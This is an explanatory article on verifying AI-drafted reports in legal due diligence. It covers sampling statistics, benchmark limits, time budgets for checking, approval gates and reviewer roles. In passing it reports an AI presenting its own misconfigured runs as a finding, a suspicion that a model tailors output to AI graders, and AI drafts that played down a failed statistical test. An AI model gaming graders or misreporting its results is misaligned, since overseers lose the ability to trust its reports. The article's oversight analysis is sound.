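# How people challenge and verify AI answers in legal review, due diligence and other high-stakes professional work

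## What it means to challenge an AI answer

Lawyers, auditors and financial analysts increasingly work from reports that an AI system drafts after reading contracts, accounts or court papers. They have to decide whether to rely on its findings and conclusion. Challenging an AI answer means giving someone the job of showing that this particular answer is wrong, incomplete or unsupported before anyone acts on it. Several easier activities can be mistaken for a challenge and leave people feeling about as confident.

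In a hypothetical deal, a buyer wants to acquire a company that has 1,200 contracts with customers, suppliers, landlords and lenders. Before signing, the buyer's lawyers carry out due diligence, which means they investigate the company's contracts, finances and risks so that the buyer knows what it is paying for while it can still negotiate a lower price, ask for protection or walk away. The seller gives them access to a data room, a collection of documents that is now almost always online. The lawyers focus much of their attention on change-of-control clauses, which give the other party to a contract certain rights, often the right to terminate, if the company changes hands. If a customer that brings in a fifth of the company's revenue can leave on the day of the sale, the buyer would want to know before signing.

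The lawyers use an AI system to review the data room. It flags 60 of the 1,200 contracts as having a change-of-control clause. Its report contains 240 statements that someone could check against a document, for example that a supply agreement runs until 2031 or that a lease requires the landlord's written consent. The report ends with the conclusion that the sale puts no major contract at risk.

A well-directed model now does in an afternoon what once took a team of junior lawyers two weeks, according to *What Cross-Border M&A Teaches About the Limits of Legal AI*, an article from Foley, a law firm that works on such deals. It divides due diligence into scoping (deciding what to examine), issue identification (reading the contracts and flagging the clauses) and remediation (deciding what the findings mean for the deal), and argues that AI has sped up only issue identification. A loosely scoped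 review might return 500 findings, of which perhaps 50 bear on the transaction, and the one that could end the deal then gets as little attention as the boilerplate. The article reflects a practitioner's experience and gives no measurements. Still, it describes the position of the buyer's lawyers well: they have a report that looks finished, but they skipped the reading that would have told them whether to believe it.

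If the report is wrong, the buyer may find out only after paying. When nobody checks AI output closely, the claims that follow can include fraud, breach of representations (the seller's assurances about the company in the sale contract) and diminished value of the business, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Due Diligence Applications Need Rigorous Human Oversight* (2026).

### Challenge, verification, spot-check and benchmark

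Verification means comparing an AI answer with the evidence it should rest on. For example, a lawyer finds the consent clause in the lease and checks whether the AI answer describes it correctly. Spot-checking means checking a few items, often whichever are handy, and accepting the rest. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers that developers and researchers use to score an AI system's general performance.

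Challenging an AI answer usually involves some verification, but while a verifier checks statements one by one, a challenger assumes the report is wrong somewhere that matters and looks for the error. The AI may have overlooked a contract, misread a clause, or drawn a conclusion that does not follow from findings that are each correct. A challenger is also given the task of finding a mistake and has to account for the attempt, unlike a colleague who happens to notice one.

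| | What people look at | Who chooses it | What a good result entitles one to believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot-check | A few items from the output | The reviewer, often by convenience | Those items are right. If the choice was random, the error rate also has a rough ceiling. |
| Verification | Statements in the output, beside their sources | Whoever plans the review | The statements compared match their sources. Nothing follows about what is missing. |
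| Benchmark | Fixed tasks with known answers | The makers of the benchmark | The system does well on average at tasks like those. |
| Challenge | One particular answer, with its statements, gaps and conclusion | The challenger, who goes for the likeliest and costliest failures | Someone tried to break this answer and could not. The value of that depends on how good the attempt was. |

People go wrong in the right-hand column. A check that finds no problems supports the report only to the extent that it would probably have found some if the report had been bad.

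### How little twenty clean contracts show

Suppose the AI should have flagged 11 of the 1,140 contracts it did not flag, and nobody working on the deal knows this. A partner picks 20 of the 1,140 at random and reads them.

The chance that the first contract is fine is 1,129 in 1,140, the chance that the next is fine too is 1,128 in 1,139, and so on. Multiplying the twenty fractions gives about 0.82, so the partner has only about an 18% chance of finding at least one missed contract. Otherwise, the partner reads twenty correctly sorted contracts and is reassured. The partner would have to read about 70 contracts for an even chance of finding at least one of the 11, and about 270 for a 95% chance.

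That calculation overstates how well the usual spot-check works, because it assumes a random draw. People tend to open short documents, familiar templates and whatever is at the top of the folder, where AI errors are unlikely to cluster. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, a study of the rules on AI in New York's courts, points out that results on clean text do not carry over to a 500-page scanned record. Bloomberg Government likewise warns that tools trained on standard commercial contracts will miss subtle risks in specialised provisions. If all 11 missed contracts are long scanned leases and the partner picks only short typed agreements, the partner will find none of them, however many they read.

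A clean random sample of n items puts an upper limit of about 3/n on the true error rate, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 95% means that at any higher error rate, fewer than one such sample in twenty would be clean. If the true error rate is p, the chance that all n items are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is approximately −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

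For the partner's 20 contracts the ceiling is 3/20, or 15%, which is 171 of the 1,140 contracts. (The exact figure is 14%, because the rule slightly overstates the ceiling for small samples.) After 60 clean contracts the ceiling falls to 5%, or 57 contracts, and after 300 it falls to 1%, or about 11. The last figure should be slightly lower, since 300 is already a quarter of the pile, but the order of magnitude is right. Reading that many would take the lawyers a week or more, and they could then only just rule out the situation they are actually in.

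The rule also assumes that the reader recognises every error. If the reader notices only half of them, the ceiling doubles to about 6/n.

Suppose that before any checking the lawyers thought there was a 30% chance that the AI had missed those 11 contracts and a 70% chance that it had missed none. A clean spot-check of 20 contracts would lower the 30% to 26%. If a challenger instead spent two days hunting for missed clauses and found none, using a method with an 80% chance of finding at least one if the AI had missed those contracts, the 30% would fall to 8%. The 80% is made up, and few teams know their own figure, which is a serious gap in most review processes. But the comparison shows that how much "we checked and found no errors" means depends on how likely the check was to find an error.

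### What a benchmark score leaves open

Someone on the buyer's side may reply that the AI system is among the best in the world and that test results prove it. The reply deserves an answer, because the systems are very good and the results are real.

The research group Epoch AI maintains an index that combines scores from many benchmarks into one number per model. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led the index and were roughly level, a tie the blogger thezvi also recorded in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Epoch then gave six models real tasks from its own staff's work and had people grade the results. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Astra averaged 65% and Fable scored 17 points higher, a difference that a firm choosing between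 them by the index would not have seen.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) helps clarify what a score like 65% means by describing the previous round, which used slightly older models. Graders applied the same list of requirements they would use for a human colleague's work, and the best models met 65% of them on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. At 65%, Epoch would have rejected every task or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it.

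One mistake from that round could also occur in a diligence report. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return any answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models can do. A reviewer who checked the 22% against the logs would have found it correct. To catch the mistake, the reviewer would have needed to ask what caused the failures and whether there was a more ordinary explanation than the stated conclusion.

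Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmark results differ from performance in real work. Benchmark makers often calibrate their tests to separate new models from older ones rather than to measure them against a human standard. They also favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models towards the test. Thezvi similarly suspects that Astra's output is tailored to what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, though it would fit the 17-point gap.

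Measurement can still be useful. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its collection because Claude Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. In that case, however, Epoch had tested its own task against its own standard. Williams writes that a benchmark measures performance on a practical matter only if the matter's task, scale and type of documents fall within the range the benchmark covers. LegalBench, a well-known collection of 162 legal reasoning tasks, can show whether a model is able to identify a type of contract clause, but not how often the model overlooks one among 1,200 contracts of mixed age, length and legibility. Williams expects that for most legal work no public benchmark will resemble the matter at hand.

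Even if a benchmark resembled real professional work, a single accuracy figure would not show how consistently a model performs. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured consistency by testing 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts came in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on one try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed across repeated runs and all the variants in a family. For the weakest models, the gap between what they got right at least once and what they got right every time reached 80 percentage points.

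These percentages are weak evidence of how well models handle contracts. The tasks are elementary and take one step, the researchers kept only starting prompts that at least one model had already failed, and 73% of the wrong answers were failures of visual perception. But the gap between being usually right and being right every time also matters in due diligence, because the buyer relies on all the statements in a report at once. If each of the 240 statements had a 97% chance of being right, independently of the others, the report would contain about seven errors on average, and the chance of it having none would be below one in a thousand. Real errors come in clusters, so independence is a simplification, but a reviewer still couldn't tell from a 97% score which statements were wrong.

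Tests closer to office work have begun to account for this. AA-AnalystAgent, a benchmark that uses real spreadsheets and reports, has a model attempt each question five times. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The same article describes a legal benchmark, Harvey LAB-AA, on which a single material factual error, such as an invented citation, reduces a submission's score on the main measure to zero, much as a client would grade it. A strong result on such a test is a good reason to choose one system over another and gives a reasonable first estimate of how many errors to expect. But the result covers only the assignments in the test, not the one the buyer's lawyers are working on.

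### What is in the report and what is missing from it

An error of commission is something false or unsupported in the output, such as a report giving a lease's expiry date as 2031 when the lease runs out in 2028. An error of omission is something missing that should be in the output, such as the 11 contracts that the AI never flagged.

As models improve, omissions probably make up a larger share of their errors. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes results on AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of projects that each draw on thousands of emails, transcripts and data files. The weaker models missed relevant files or returned unusable work. The stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that emerge only from combining several sources. The leader at the time, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks. Later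 models have surely changed that figure, but the pattern is more worrying, because the dangerous clause in a data room is often in a later amendment to a contract whose main text looks harmless.

Under New York's rules and professional guidance, lawyers should understand an AI tool's limits, verify its output in proportion to the task, and review and certify what they file. Williams interprets these duties as requiring what automation researchers call appropriate reliance, which means accepting output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Measuring this would mean tracking how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. Williams finds that existing studies of legal AI count how often tools fail but leave out how severe the failures are and how easily a reviewer would detect them.

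Institutions have filled the gap with training, checklists and instructions to review. These measures can fail, as they did in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 Mississippi case. A lawyer filed documents with invented material even though the law firm's written policy required independent verification of AI output. The policy didn't specify how much verification that tool and that task called for.

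Williams goes further on errors of omission and holds that reviewing the output cannot catch them, even in principle. An error of commission leaves a trace, such as a citation or quotation, that a reader can look up. Because an omission leaves no trace in the output, the reader can find it only by redoing the work the tool was supposed to do.

The premise is sound, because even a careful reading of the report cannot reveal the 11 contracts that do not appear in it. But the conclusion about redoing the work is too strong, as one of Williams's own examples shows. A New York judge has complained of AI-drafted filings that ignore controlling decisions of the Appellate Division. The judge could see the omission because a judge in that court already knows which decisions control. Similarly, a lawyer who has worked for the company for years may read the report and ask why its biggest customer is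 not among the 60. To notice an omission, a reader needs some knowledge from outside the report, and redoing the work is the most thorough and most expensive way to get it.

Williams also argues that the statistics lawyers already trust do not carry over to generated text. For more than a decade, courts have accepted technology-assisted review, in which software sorts the documents in a lawsuit into relevant and irrelevant. Its users can measure recall, the share of all relevant documents that the software found, and precision, the share of its selections that are relevant. They can do so because the set of documents is fixed, people can establish the right answer for a sample with reasonable effort, and the legal standard is itself a rate. On Williams's account, a generated document meets none of these conditions. It is a single piece of writing, so there are no repeated trials to estimate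 from. Reviewing it can take as much work as writing it afresh. And one invented citation in a court filing can be a disaster, however good the average is.

This is right when applied to a memo. Suppose the buyer's lawyers ask the AI for ten pages on whether the sale endangers the company's key relationships. There is no list of everything the memo should mention, and two good lawyers would draw up different ones. Without a list, there is no total to take a percentage of, so "the memo covers 90% of the relevant points" has no definite meaning.

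Sorting the 1,200 contracts is different, because each one either has a change-of-control clause or does not, and a lawyer can usually settle which by reading it. The number of contracts is fixed, and accuracy and recall are calculated the same way whether or not a generative model attached the labels. If all 60 flags are correct and the AI missed 11 contracts, it labelled 1,189 of 1,200 correctly, which is 99%, but it found only 60 of the 71 contracts with the clause, a recall of 85%. A vendor would presumably quote the 99%. The lawyers cannot know in advance how many contracts the AI missed, but they can estimate the number by sampling the unflagged ones, as litigators have long done with documents.

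The 240 statements fall somewhere in between. Williams's claim that statistical methods do not apply to a generated document is too broad here, because the statements form a fixed list once the report exists. A reviewer can number them, draw 60 at random and compare each with its source. If all 60 match, the rule of three puts the error rate among the 240 at no more than about 5%, or 12 statements. This estimate is valid for this report, but it does not cover the next report or any statement that the AI should have made and did not.

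Williams's point about rates still holds, even for sorting contracts. A recall of 85% might be tolerable if the 11 missed contracts are for office plants and photocopiers. If one of them is with the customer that brings in a fifth of the revenue, the other 1,199 labels do little to make up for it. A random sample gives both kinds of miss equal weight, although the second matters more to the buyer.

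If the lawyers reread all 1,200 contracts, they would have their answer, but they would lose the two weeks the AI saved them. Williams cites this problem as the verification-value paradox. The more work a tool saves, the more there is to check by hand, and the net gain can shrink to almost nothing. The lawyers can avoid this only by checking some things closely and others lightly or not at all, and they can defend that choice only if they had a better reason for it than convenience.

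## Deciding what to check and how hard

Before the buyer's lawyers can decide what to check closely, someone has to break the AI's paragraphs into a list of the 240 statements they make. A careless split causes trouble later, because the reviewers will work from the list and may never go back to the report.

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, give three requirements for such a list. Every statement on it must follow from the original text. The list must cover every checkable claim in the text. Each statement must also include enough context that checking it gives the same verdict as checking the original would. Lawyers will probably have trouble with the context requirement most often. Suppose the report says that, since a 2023 amendment, the tenant needs the landlord's consent only to assign the lease. If the list leaves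 out the amendment, a reviewer may open the original lease, find a clause that requires consent in more cases, and mark a correct statement as wrong.

It is less clear how finely to split statements. Metropolitansky and Larson note that a sentence about plastic bag bans in California and New York can be split into one statement per state, and then further, down to "California exists". They don't set a requirement for how finely to split, partly because earlier studies found that finer splitting does not consistently improve fact-checking. A law firm could reasonably stop splitting once one person can check each statement against one clause. A statement that draws on several documents, such as "no top-ten customer can terminate", should also stay on the list whole, because the AI may have picked the wrong ten customers.

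Some statements have two possible meanings. "The customer may terminate if control changes" might cover only a sale of the company, or also a sale of its parent. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026), a framework for checking research results that AI produced, recommends splitting a statement into its two readings and checking both when one could be true and the other false. Metropolitansky and Larson's software instead sets aside any sentence whose meaning it cannot resolve. That may be fine for general fact-checking, but in due diligence the unclear clauses are often the ones people later dispute.

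### Sorting the 240 statements

The lawyers can then rank the statements by how much harm an error would do if nobody caught it before the work was used, how likely an error is, and how long a check would take. To judge harm, they can ask what the buyer would do differently if the statement were false. Errors are more likely in scanned documents, specialised provisions and contracts with several amendments. Checking a date on page one takes a minute, while working out what three amendments did to a consent right may take an hour.

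Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem in *DeepFact*, where specialists checked long AI research reports. A report could contain hundreds of statements and checking one could take hours, so the researchers sampled 40 per report, favouring statements that were important and at risk of error.

Missing citations make checking take longer. In the AI research reports evaluated for the benchmark *DEER* (2025), only 62.5% of the checkable statements had an explicit citation. If the diligence report is similar, 90 of its 240 statements have no citation, and a reviewer has to find the relevant clause before checking each one. The lawyers should have the AI add a clause reference to every statement before anyone starts checking.

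In the deal, the top tier might hold 30 statements that the conclusion depends on, such as those about the largest customers' termination rights and the terms of the bank loans. If the buyer had known that one of these was wrong, it might have paid less or abandoned the deal. A middle tier of 90 covers contracts that create work but would not change the decision, such as one with a mid-sized supplier whose consent the buyer needs before closing. The remaining 120 concern photocopiers, office plants and addresses for notices. When it is unclear which tier a statement belongs in, the lawyers should decide by how much harm an error would do, so a statement about the biggest customer stays in the top tier even if the AI has probably got it right. The 11 contracts that the AI failed to flag are in none of the tiers, so the lawyers have to set aside separate time to look for omissions.

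### How many minutes a statement deserves

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) offers a model for converting these rankings into minutes. Lijo wrote it for whole drafts and assumed that each contains at most one error that matters. That assumption also suits a single statement fairly well.

Suppose a statement is wrong and a reviewer needs k minutes on average to find the error. The chance of having found it after V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/k). With k = 5, the reviewer finds 63% of errors in five minutes, 86% in ten and 95% in fifteen. Each extra minute therefore adds less than the one before.

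An error that the reviewer finds takes R minutes to repair. One that the reviewer misses takes up c minutes later, often of someone else's time. Finding an error therefore saves c − R minutes. If a share q of the statements is wrong, the first minute of checking has a chance of about q/k of finding an error, so it saves q(c − R)/k minutes on average. Checking is worthwhile only if that saving is more than one minute, so q must be above k/(c − R).

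When q is above the threshold, the reviewer should keep checking until the next minute of checking would save exactly one minute. After V minutes, the chance that an unfound error remains is q × e^(−V/k), so the reviewer should stop when q × e^(−V/k) × (c − R)/k = 1. Solving for V gives the best checking time, V = k × ln(q/threshold).

In this example, k is 5 minutes, R is 10 minutes and the error rate q is 5%. If an escaped error in the middle tier causes a loss of 600 minutes, or ten hours of work, the threshold is 5/590, about 0.85%. The error rate is 5.9 times that, and the logarithm of 5.9 is about 1.77, so the best checking time is about 9 minutes. If an error in the top tier causes a loss of 6,000 minutes, the threshold falls to 0.083% and the best time rises to about 20 minutes. An error in the bottom tier might cause a loss of only an hour, which makes the threshold 5/50, or 10%.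 The 5% error rate is below that, so the lawyers should not check those statements one by one.

| Tier | Statements | Cost of an escaped error | Checking time for each | Total checking time | Errors likely to escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 30 | 6,000 minutes | 20 minutes | 10 hours | 0.03 |
| Middle | 90 | 600 minutes | 9 minutes | 13 hours | 0.8 |
| Bottom | 120 | 60 minutes | none | none | 6 |

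That is about three working days. If the lawyers spread the same hours evenly, each statement would get just under 6 minutes. The expected number of missed errors in the top tier would rise from 0.03 to almost 0.5, and the later cost of all missed errors would nearly quadruple.

These inputs are guesses, and few firms have measured their own. But the best checking time grows only with the logarithm of the error rate and of the cost of an error, so doubling either adds only about three and a half minutes. Even if losing the biggest customer costs ten times the figure used for the top tier, the best time is 32 minutes.

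A reviewer who follows the formula stops checking when the chance of a remaining error has fallen to the threshold, however high it was at the start. If a better AI system cut the error rate from 5% to 2%, middle-tier checks would shrink from 9 minutes to 4, but 0.85% of the statements would still be wrong afterwards. A better system saves time, but it reduces the errors left after checking only once its own error rate drops below the threshold. Making errors easier to find reduces the errors left even before that point. If clause references cut k from 5 minutes to 2.5, the threshold would halve, about half as many errors would escape, and each check would take 6 minutes instead of 9.

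A random sample from the bottom tier can still test the assumed 5%, but it can't clear the whole tier. In *More Claims, Less Evidence*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) imagine a report that is equally likely to be clean or to contain two false statements. To be 80% sure it is clean, a reviewer has to check 5 statements out of 10, or 40 out of 80, and find no errors. By their formula, the reviewer would have to check 60 of the 120 statements in the bottom tier. If the reviewer checks only five statements regardless of the report's length, the chance that a bad report passes rises from 22% at 10 statements to 88% at 80. Padding an AI report with true but trivial statements therefore makes it harder to vet, and Bańka and Chudziak suggest limiting the output's length if reviewers can't check more statements as it grows.

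### What over-trust costs

Suppose a run of good reports has convinced one of the lawyers that the error rate is 0.5% when it is really 5%. In the top tier, this lawyer checks each statement for 9 minutes instead of 20. This looks efficient, but ten times as many errors get through than with the full 20 minutes. Counting the consequences of those errors, the net loss is about 34 minutes per statement. In the middle tier, the believed rate of 0.5% is below the threshold for checking, so the lawyer checks nothing. This saves 9 minutes per statement but leads to a net loss of about 16.

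Lijo finds that, in general, over-trusting the AI by a factor of m adds k × (m − 1 − ln m) minutes, provided the person still does some checking. Distrusting it by a factor of ten adds much less time than over-trusting it by the same factor, about 7 minutes per statement here. Lawyers who are unsure of the error rate should therefore assume a high one.

They could stop checking the middle tier if they knew that its error rate was below 0.85%. Establishing that at 95% confidence takes 352 audits without a single error (the rule of three gives about 3/0.0085). The top tier would need almost 3,600. The whole report has only 240 statements, so no single deal can supply the evidence. A firm would have to pool audits from many deals with similar contracts.

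### The test on an AI reviewer

Lijo tested parts of the model on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5. The reviewer received short briefs that gave revenue, net income and operating margin for three companies, nine figures in all. Lijo planted one wrong figure in a known share of the briefs. The reviewer could look up one line of one company's accounts at a time. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each missed error as 600, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of briefs contained an error.

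When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, the reviewer checked more figures as the rate rose, but in 96% of reviews it looked up either every figure or none. At a 2% error rate, it checked nothing in three out of four reviews. At 5% it checked everything in 54% of reviews, and at 10% or higher it always checked everything.

Lijo then gave the reviewer 40 briefs with a true error rate of 30%. When the reviewer knew the rate, it caught every wrong figure. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it made about seven fewer lookups per brief and missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of the briefs. By the time values in its instructions, this saved 21 minutes per brief but lost 135. The reviewer corrected every error that its lookups exposed, so it missed errors only because it did not open the lines that would have exposed them. A warning to treat the 3% as unverified made little difference. In 26 of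 40 reviews, the reviewer noted that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing.

The experiment used one AI model following costs written into its prompt, with planted errors and no people, so inferring lawyers' habits from it would be a stretch. The times of 9 and 20 minutes also depend on one detection curve. When Lijo simulated curves of other shapes, the logarithmic rule failed, although over-trust still never did better. The experiment didn't test the prediction that a better AI leaves the share of escaped errors unchanged.

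### Checking without a plan

Most people who check AI output don't use tiers or a time budget. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked at least sometimes and 13% said they always did. A quarter mentioned comparing the output with other sources. Some roughly judged the potential harm and checked whatever would go to a client or might embarrass them. Those who skipped checking said the task was unimportant, they had come to trust the AI, or checking defeated the purpose of using it.

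The respondents were members of the public describing their own behaviour, so the percentages are weak evidence about law firms. About 11% said they checked when something looked suspicious, which is still worrying because, as Kelley and colleagues note, an error that looks right never triggers that kind of check. For example, if an AI summary says a lease expires in 2031 when it expires in 2028, the wrong date looks as plausible as the right one.

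People with research training also seem to favour light checks. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) collected about 500 accounts of how scientists check code written by AI. Most often, they ran the code and looked at the result. Only 7.5% of the accounts mentioned a comparison with an independent reference such as published results, 2.8% mentioned automated tests and 2.0% mentioned review by another person. The scientists may have done other checks that they didn't think worth reporting.

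*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) shows mathematically that a worker with accurate beliefs and no bias can still rationally check less than the employer needs. Lijo's formula shows why. Suppose the buyer loses 6,000 minutes when an error in the top tier is missed, but the junior lawyer who missed it loses only 100. Checking is then worthwhile for the lawyer only if the error rate is above 5/90, or 5.6%. The actual rate is 5%, so the lawyer's best personal choice is to check nothing. The paper's mathematics also implies that a tiny difference in the ability to spot errors can separate workers who check carefully from those who don't check at all. A firm that wants 20 minutes spent on each statement should therefore set the time itself.

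### When to check

If the AI started from the wrong question, checking only at the end does not help, however much time is budgeted for it. If the AI took "change of control" to cover only a sale of the company's assets, all 240 statements in its report could match their sources, but the report would be useless for a sale of the company's shares. An early gate, a point at which work stops until a named person approves it, could catch such a mistake before the AI builds on it.

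Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, tested approval gates on an AI system that does economics research, from choosing a question to drafting the paper. They compared two versions, both on Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the free-running version, the AI wrote its own code for the data and statistics and moved from stage to stage without approval. In the constrained version, fixed code did the computation, and a person had to approve the research question, then the identification strategy (the argument for reading a correlation as cause and effect), and finally publication. That person chose the question before seeing any results and approved the strategy before seeing the final estimates, so an exciting finding could not sway them to approve a weak design.

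Three experts graded the runs without knowing which version had produced them. They found critical failures in 72 of 100 free-running runs and 16 of 100 constrained ones. The gap was widest (88% against 16%) on a population register from Qing-dynasty China, the least familiar of the four datasets. This suggests that gates and fixed code are most useful on unusual material, though those two percentages come from only 25 runs each.

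The constrained version had both gates and fixed code, so the main comparison cannot show which of them helped. Zhu and colleagues ran another 80 trials on two of the datasets to separate them, with these failure rates:

| | Human gates | No human gates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 4 of 20 (20%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |
| Code written by the AI | 9 of 20 (45%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |

With fixed code, 11 of 40 runs failed, compared with 23 of 40 with code written by the AI. With gates, 13 of 40 failed, compared with 21 of 40 without. If gates had no effect, chance would still produce a gap this large about one time in nine. The evidence for fixed code is therefore stronger than the evidence for gates, despite the emphasis in the paper's title.

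The scoring also favours the gated version. Zhu and colleagues counted a run as a success if the person at a gate found a serious flaw and refused to publish, because no bad paper got out. The free-running version had no way to withhold a paper. In one gated run, the AI proposed to measure how a rural health insurance scheme affected inflammation. A standard test showed that the groups had already been diverging before the scheme began. Early AI drafts played this down, and the person at the last gate declined to publish. That was a good outcome, but the run didn't produce a finished paper.

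Experts graded identification strategy separately, and on that criterion the constrained version cut the share of inadequate runs from 69% to 35%. Only 16% of the constrained runs counted as failures of any kind, so at least 19 of the 100 had a weak design but did not count as failures, presumably because someone stopped them before their reports went out. A buyer's lawyers would welcome having fewer weak designs and stopping many of the rest, but if they withhold a report, they still have to write another one before signing.

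In the deal, ordinary software can add up revenue by customer and calculate expiry dates, which leaves the AI to read the clauses. The lawyers would place the first gate before the AI starts, to settle what counts as a change of control and as a major contract. The second would come after the AI flags contracts and before it draws a conclusion, and the third before the report reaches the buyer. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* places human decisions at much the same points.

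People are more likely to resent the middle gate than the other gates. In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), users of the AI agent OpenClaw were content to check before or after a run. They objected when the agent interrupted its work to ask about steps they had already approved, or asked somewhere they could not answer. But a check at the end can miss things that an earlier one would catch. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) describes an agent error that was hard to detect in the final output but became visible when people could see that a link between two steps was missing. The lawyers can check midway without being interrupted if they split the job into two runs. The first run produces the list of flagged contracts, someone approves or corrects the list, and the second run drafts the conclusion from it.

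### When not to rely on review

Tiers, minutes and gates all rest on the assumption that people can judge AI output well enough to justify the effort. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, rejects that assumption for patent offices, courts and academic journals, where anyone may submit and AI makes submitting easy. Having AI judge the content introduces the AI's own errors, and having people judge it uses up their already scarce time. If the review workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays the problem by only 2.6 years. Naito would therefore cap the amount that enters review, using features that a clerk can count, such as pages, patent claims and references. Submitters who exceed the limits would have to wait, but nobody would lose the right to submit or to use AI.

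Some evidence supports the worry. Naito cites research on patent examiners who were given fewer hours per application when they were promoted. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. The cap is untested. Naito's simulation estimates that it would gain a median of three years, but that estimate rests on assumed figures.

The argument does not cover the deal under Naito's own conditions, because the seller's data room is fixed and the buyer's lawyers decide how much AI output to ask for. The doubt about human judgement is harder to dismiss. In *DeepFact*, Huang and colleagues hid test statements among the research claims, and specialists working alone in their own fields judged only 60.8% of the test statements correctly. Most of those statements contained planted errors, and settling a research claim is usually harder than reading a clause,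 so lawyers should do better on expiry dates. They may not do better at working out whether three amendments and a side letter together let the biggest customer leave.

Restricting the use of AI makes sense for questions like that, even inside a law firm. A lawyer who checks the answer properly has to read all four documents, and then hardly needs the AI's version. The buyer's lawyers could therefore decide at the start to read the largest customers' contracts themselves and accept no AI conclusion about them.

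## Choosing and briefing the reviewers

The plan for the 240 statements calls for about three working days of checking, and the lawyers still have to decide who will do it. They could use the person who ran the AI system or someone else, and a junior or a specialist. They could also rely on one careful reader or several. Many firms would have a few senior people look the report over, but a case in Chicago shows how that can fail.

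### Three partners and 58 cases

In January 2025 a jury awarded $24 million against the Chicago Housing Authority because two children had suffered brain damage from lead paint in one of its apartments. The authority's law firm challenged the verdict in a motion that cited about 58 cases, including one, *Mack v. Anderson*, that did not exist.

The Circuit Court of Cook County's order in *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority* (2025) describes how a motion got through a law firm's review. A partner with eleven years' experience drafted parts of it with ChatGPT and did not read the cases ChatGPT supplied. She knew that three other partners would see her work, and she told the judge she understood it would go through several layers of review. One of the three, a co-head of the firm's appellate group, led the drafting team. Another, the lead trial partner, signed the motion after what he called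 a final look-through for typos and for facts about the trial. He said that neither he nor anyone else expected him to check the citations to 58 cases.

Nobody in the court's account had the job of opening the cited cases. The opposing lawyer opened them and spent 59.5 hours on the problem. The judge counted fourteen places where the motion misrepresented the law. In one, the motion cited a decision as cutting a damages award that the court had expressly refused to cut. The judge ordered the lead partner to pay $10,000 and the firm to pay $49,500, and struck out two sections of the motion, so the client lost those arguments.

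According to the order, the firm blamed AI for only two invented cases across three filings, and the judge noted that this left the other false quotations and holdings unexplained. Mondaq's *AI Court Filing Sanctions* attributes all fourteen to AI misuse, but some may have been human carelessness. A reviewer who read the cases would have caught the errors whatever their cause.

Until five days before the filing, the firm's policy barred lawyers from using AI without approval. After that, it required them to review AI output meticulously. The lead partner argued that, because of the ban, he had no reason to suspect that a case was invented. The judge saw some merit in his point that a lead partner can't read everything, but held that a reasonable inquiry would at least have included reading a newly discovered, favourable case on the central dispute of the trial.

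Three reviewers can be worse than one if each assumes someone else has checked. As a hypothetical example, suppose a lawyer assigned to check citations has an 80% chance of catching a fake one, while a partner who assumes someone else has checked has a 10% chance. Three such partners, working independently, would catch it 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³), and the firm would need sixteen of them to match the assigned lawyer.

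### What bank regulators call effective challenge

Banks faced a similar problem earlier with the statistical models they use for tasks such as estimating loan losses. In 2011 the Federal Reserve issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, which asked banks to subject those models to "effective challenge". This requires challengers who have an incentive to look for faults, the competence to recognise them, and enough influence in the organisation to get them fixed.

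On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced that guidance with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps the term "effective challenge", which now means critical analysis by experts who should be independent enough to stay objective and have the standing and influence to bring about changes. It treats incentives separately, as a possible conflict of interest between the people who develop a model and the people who validate it.

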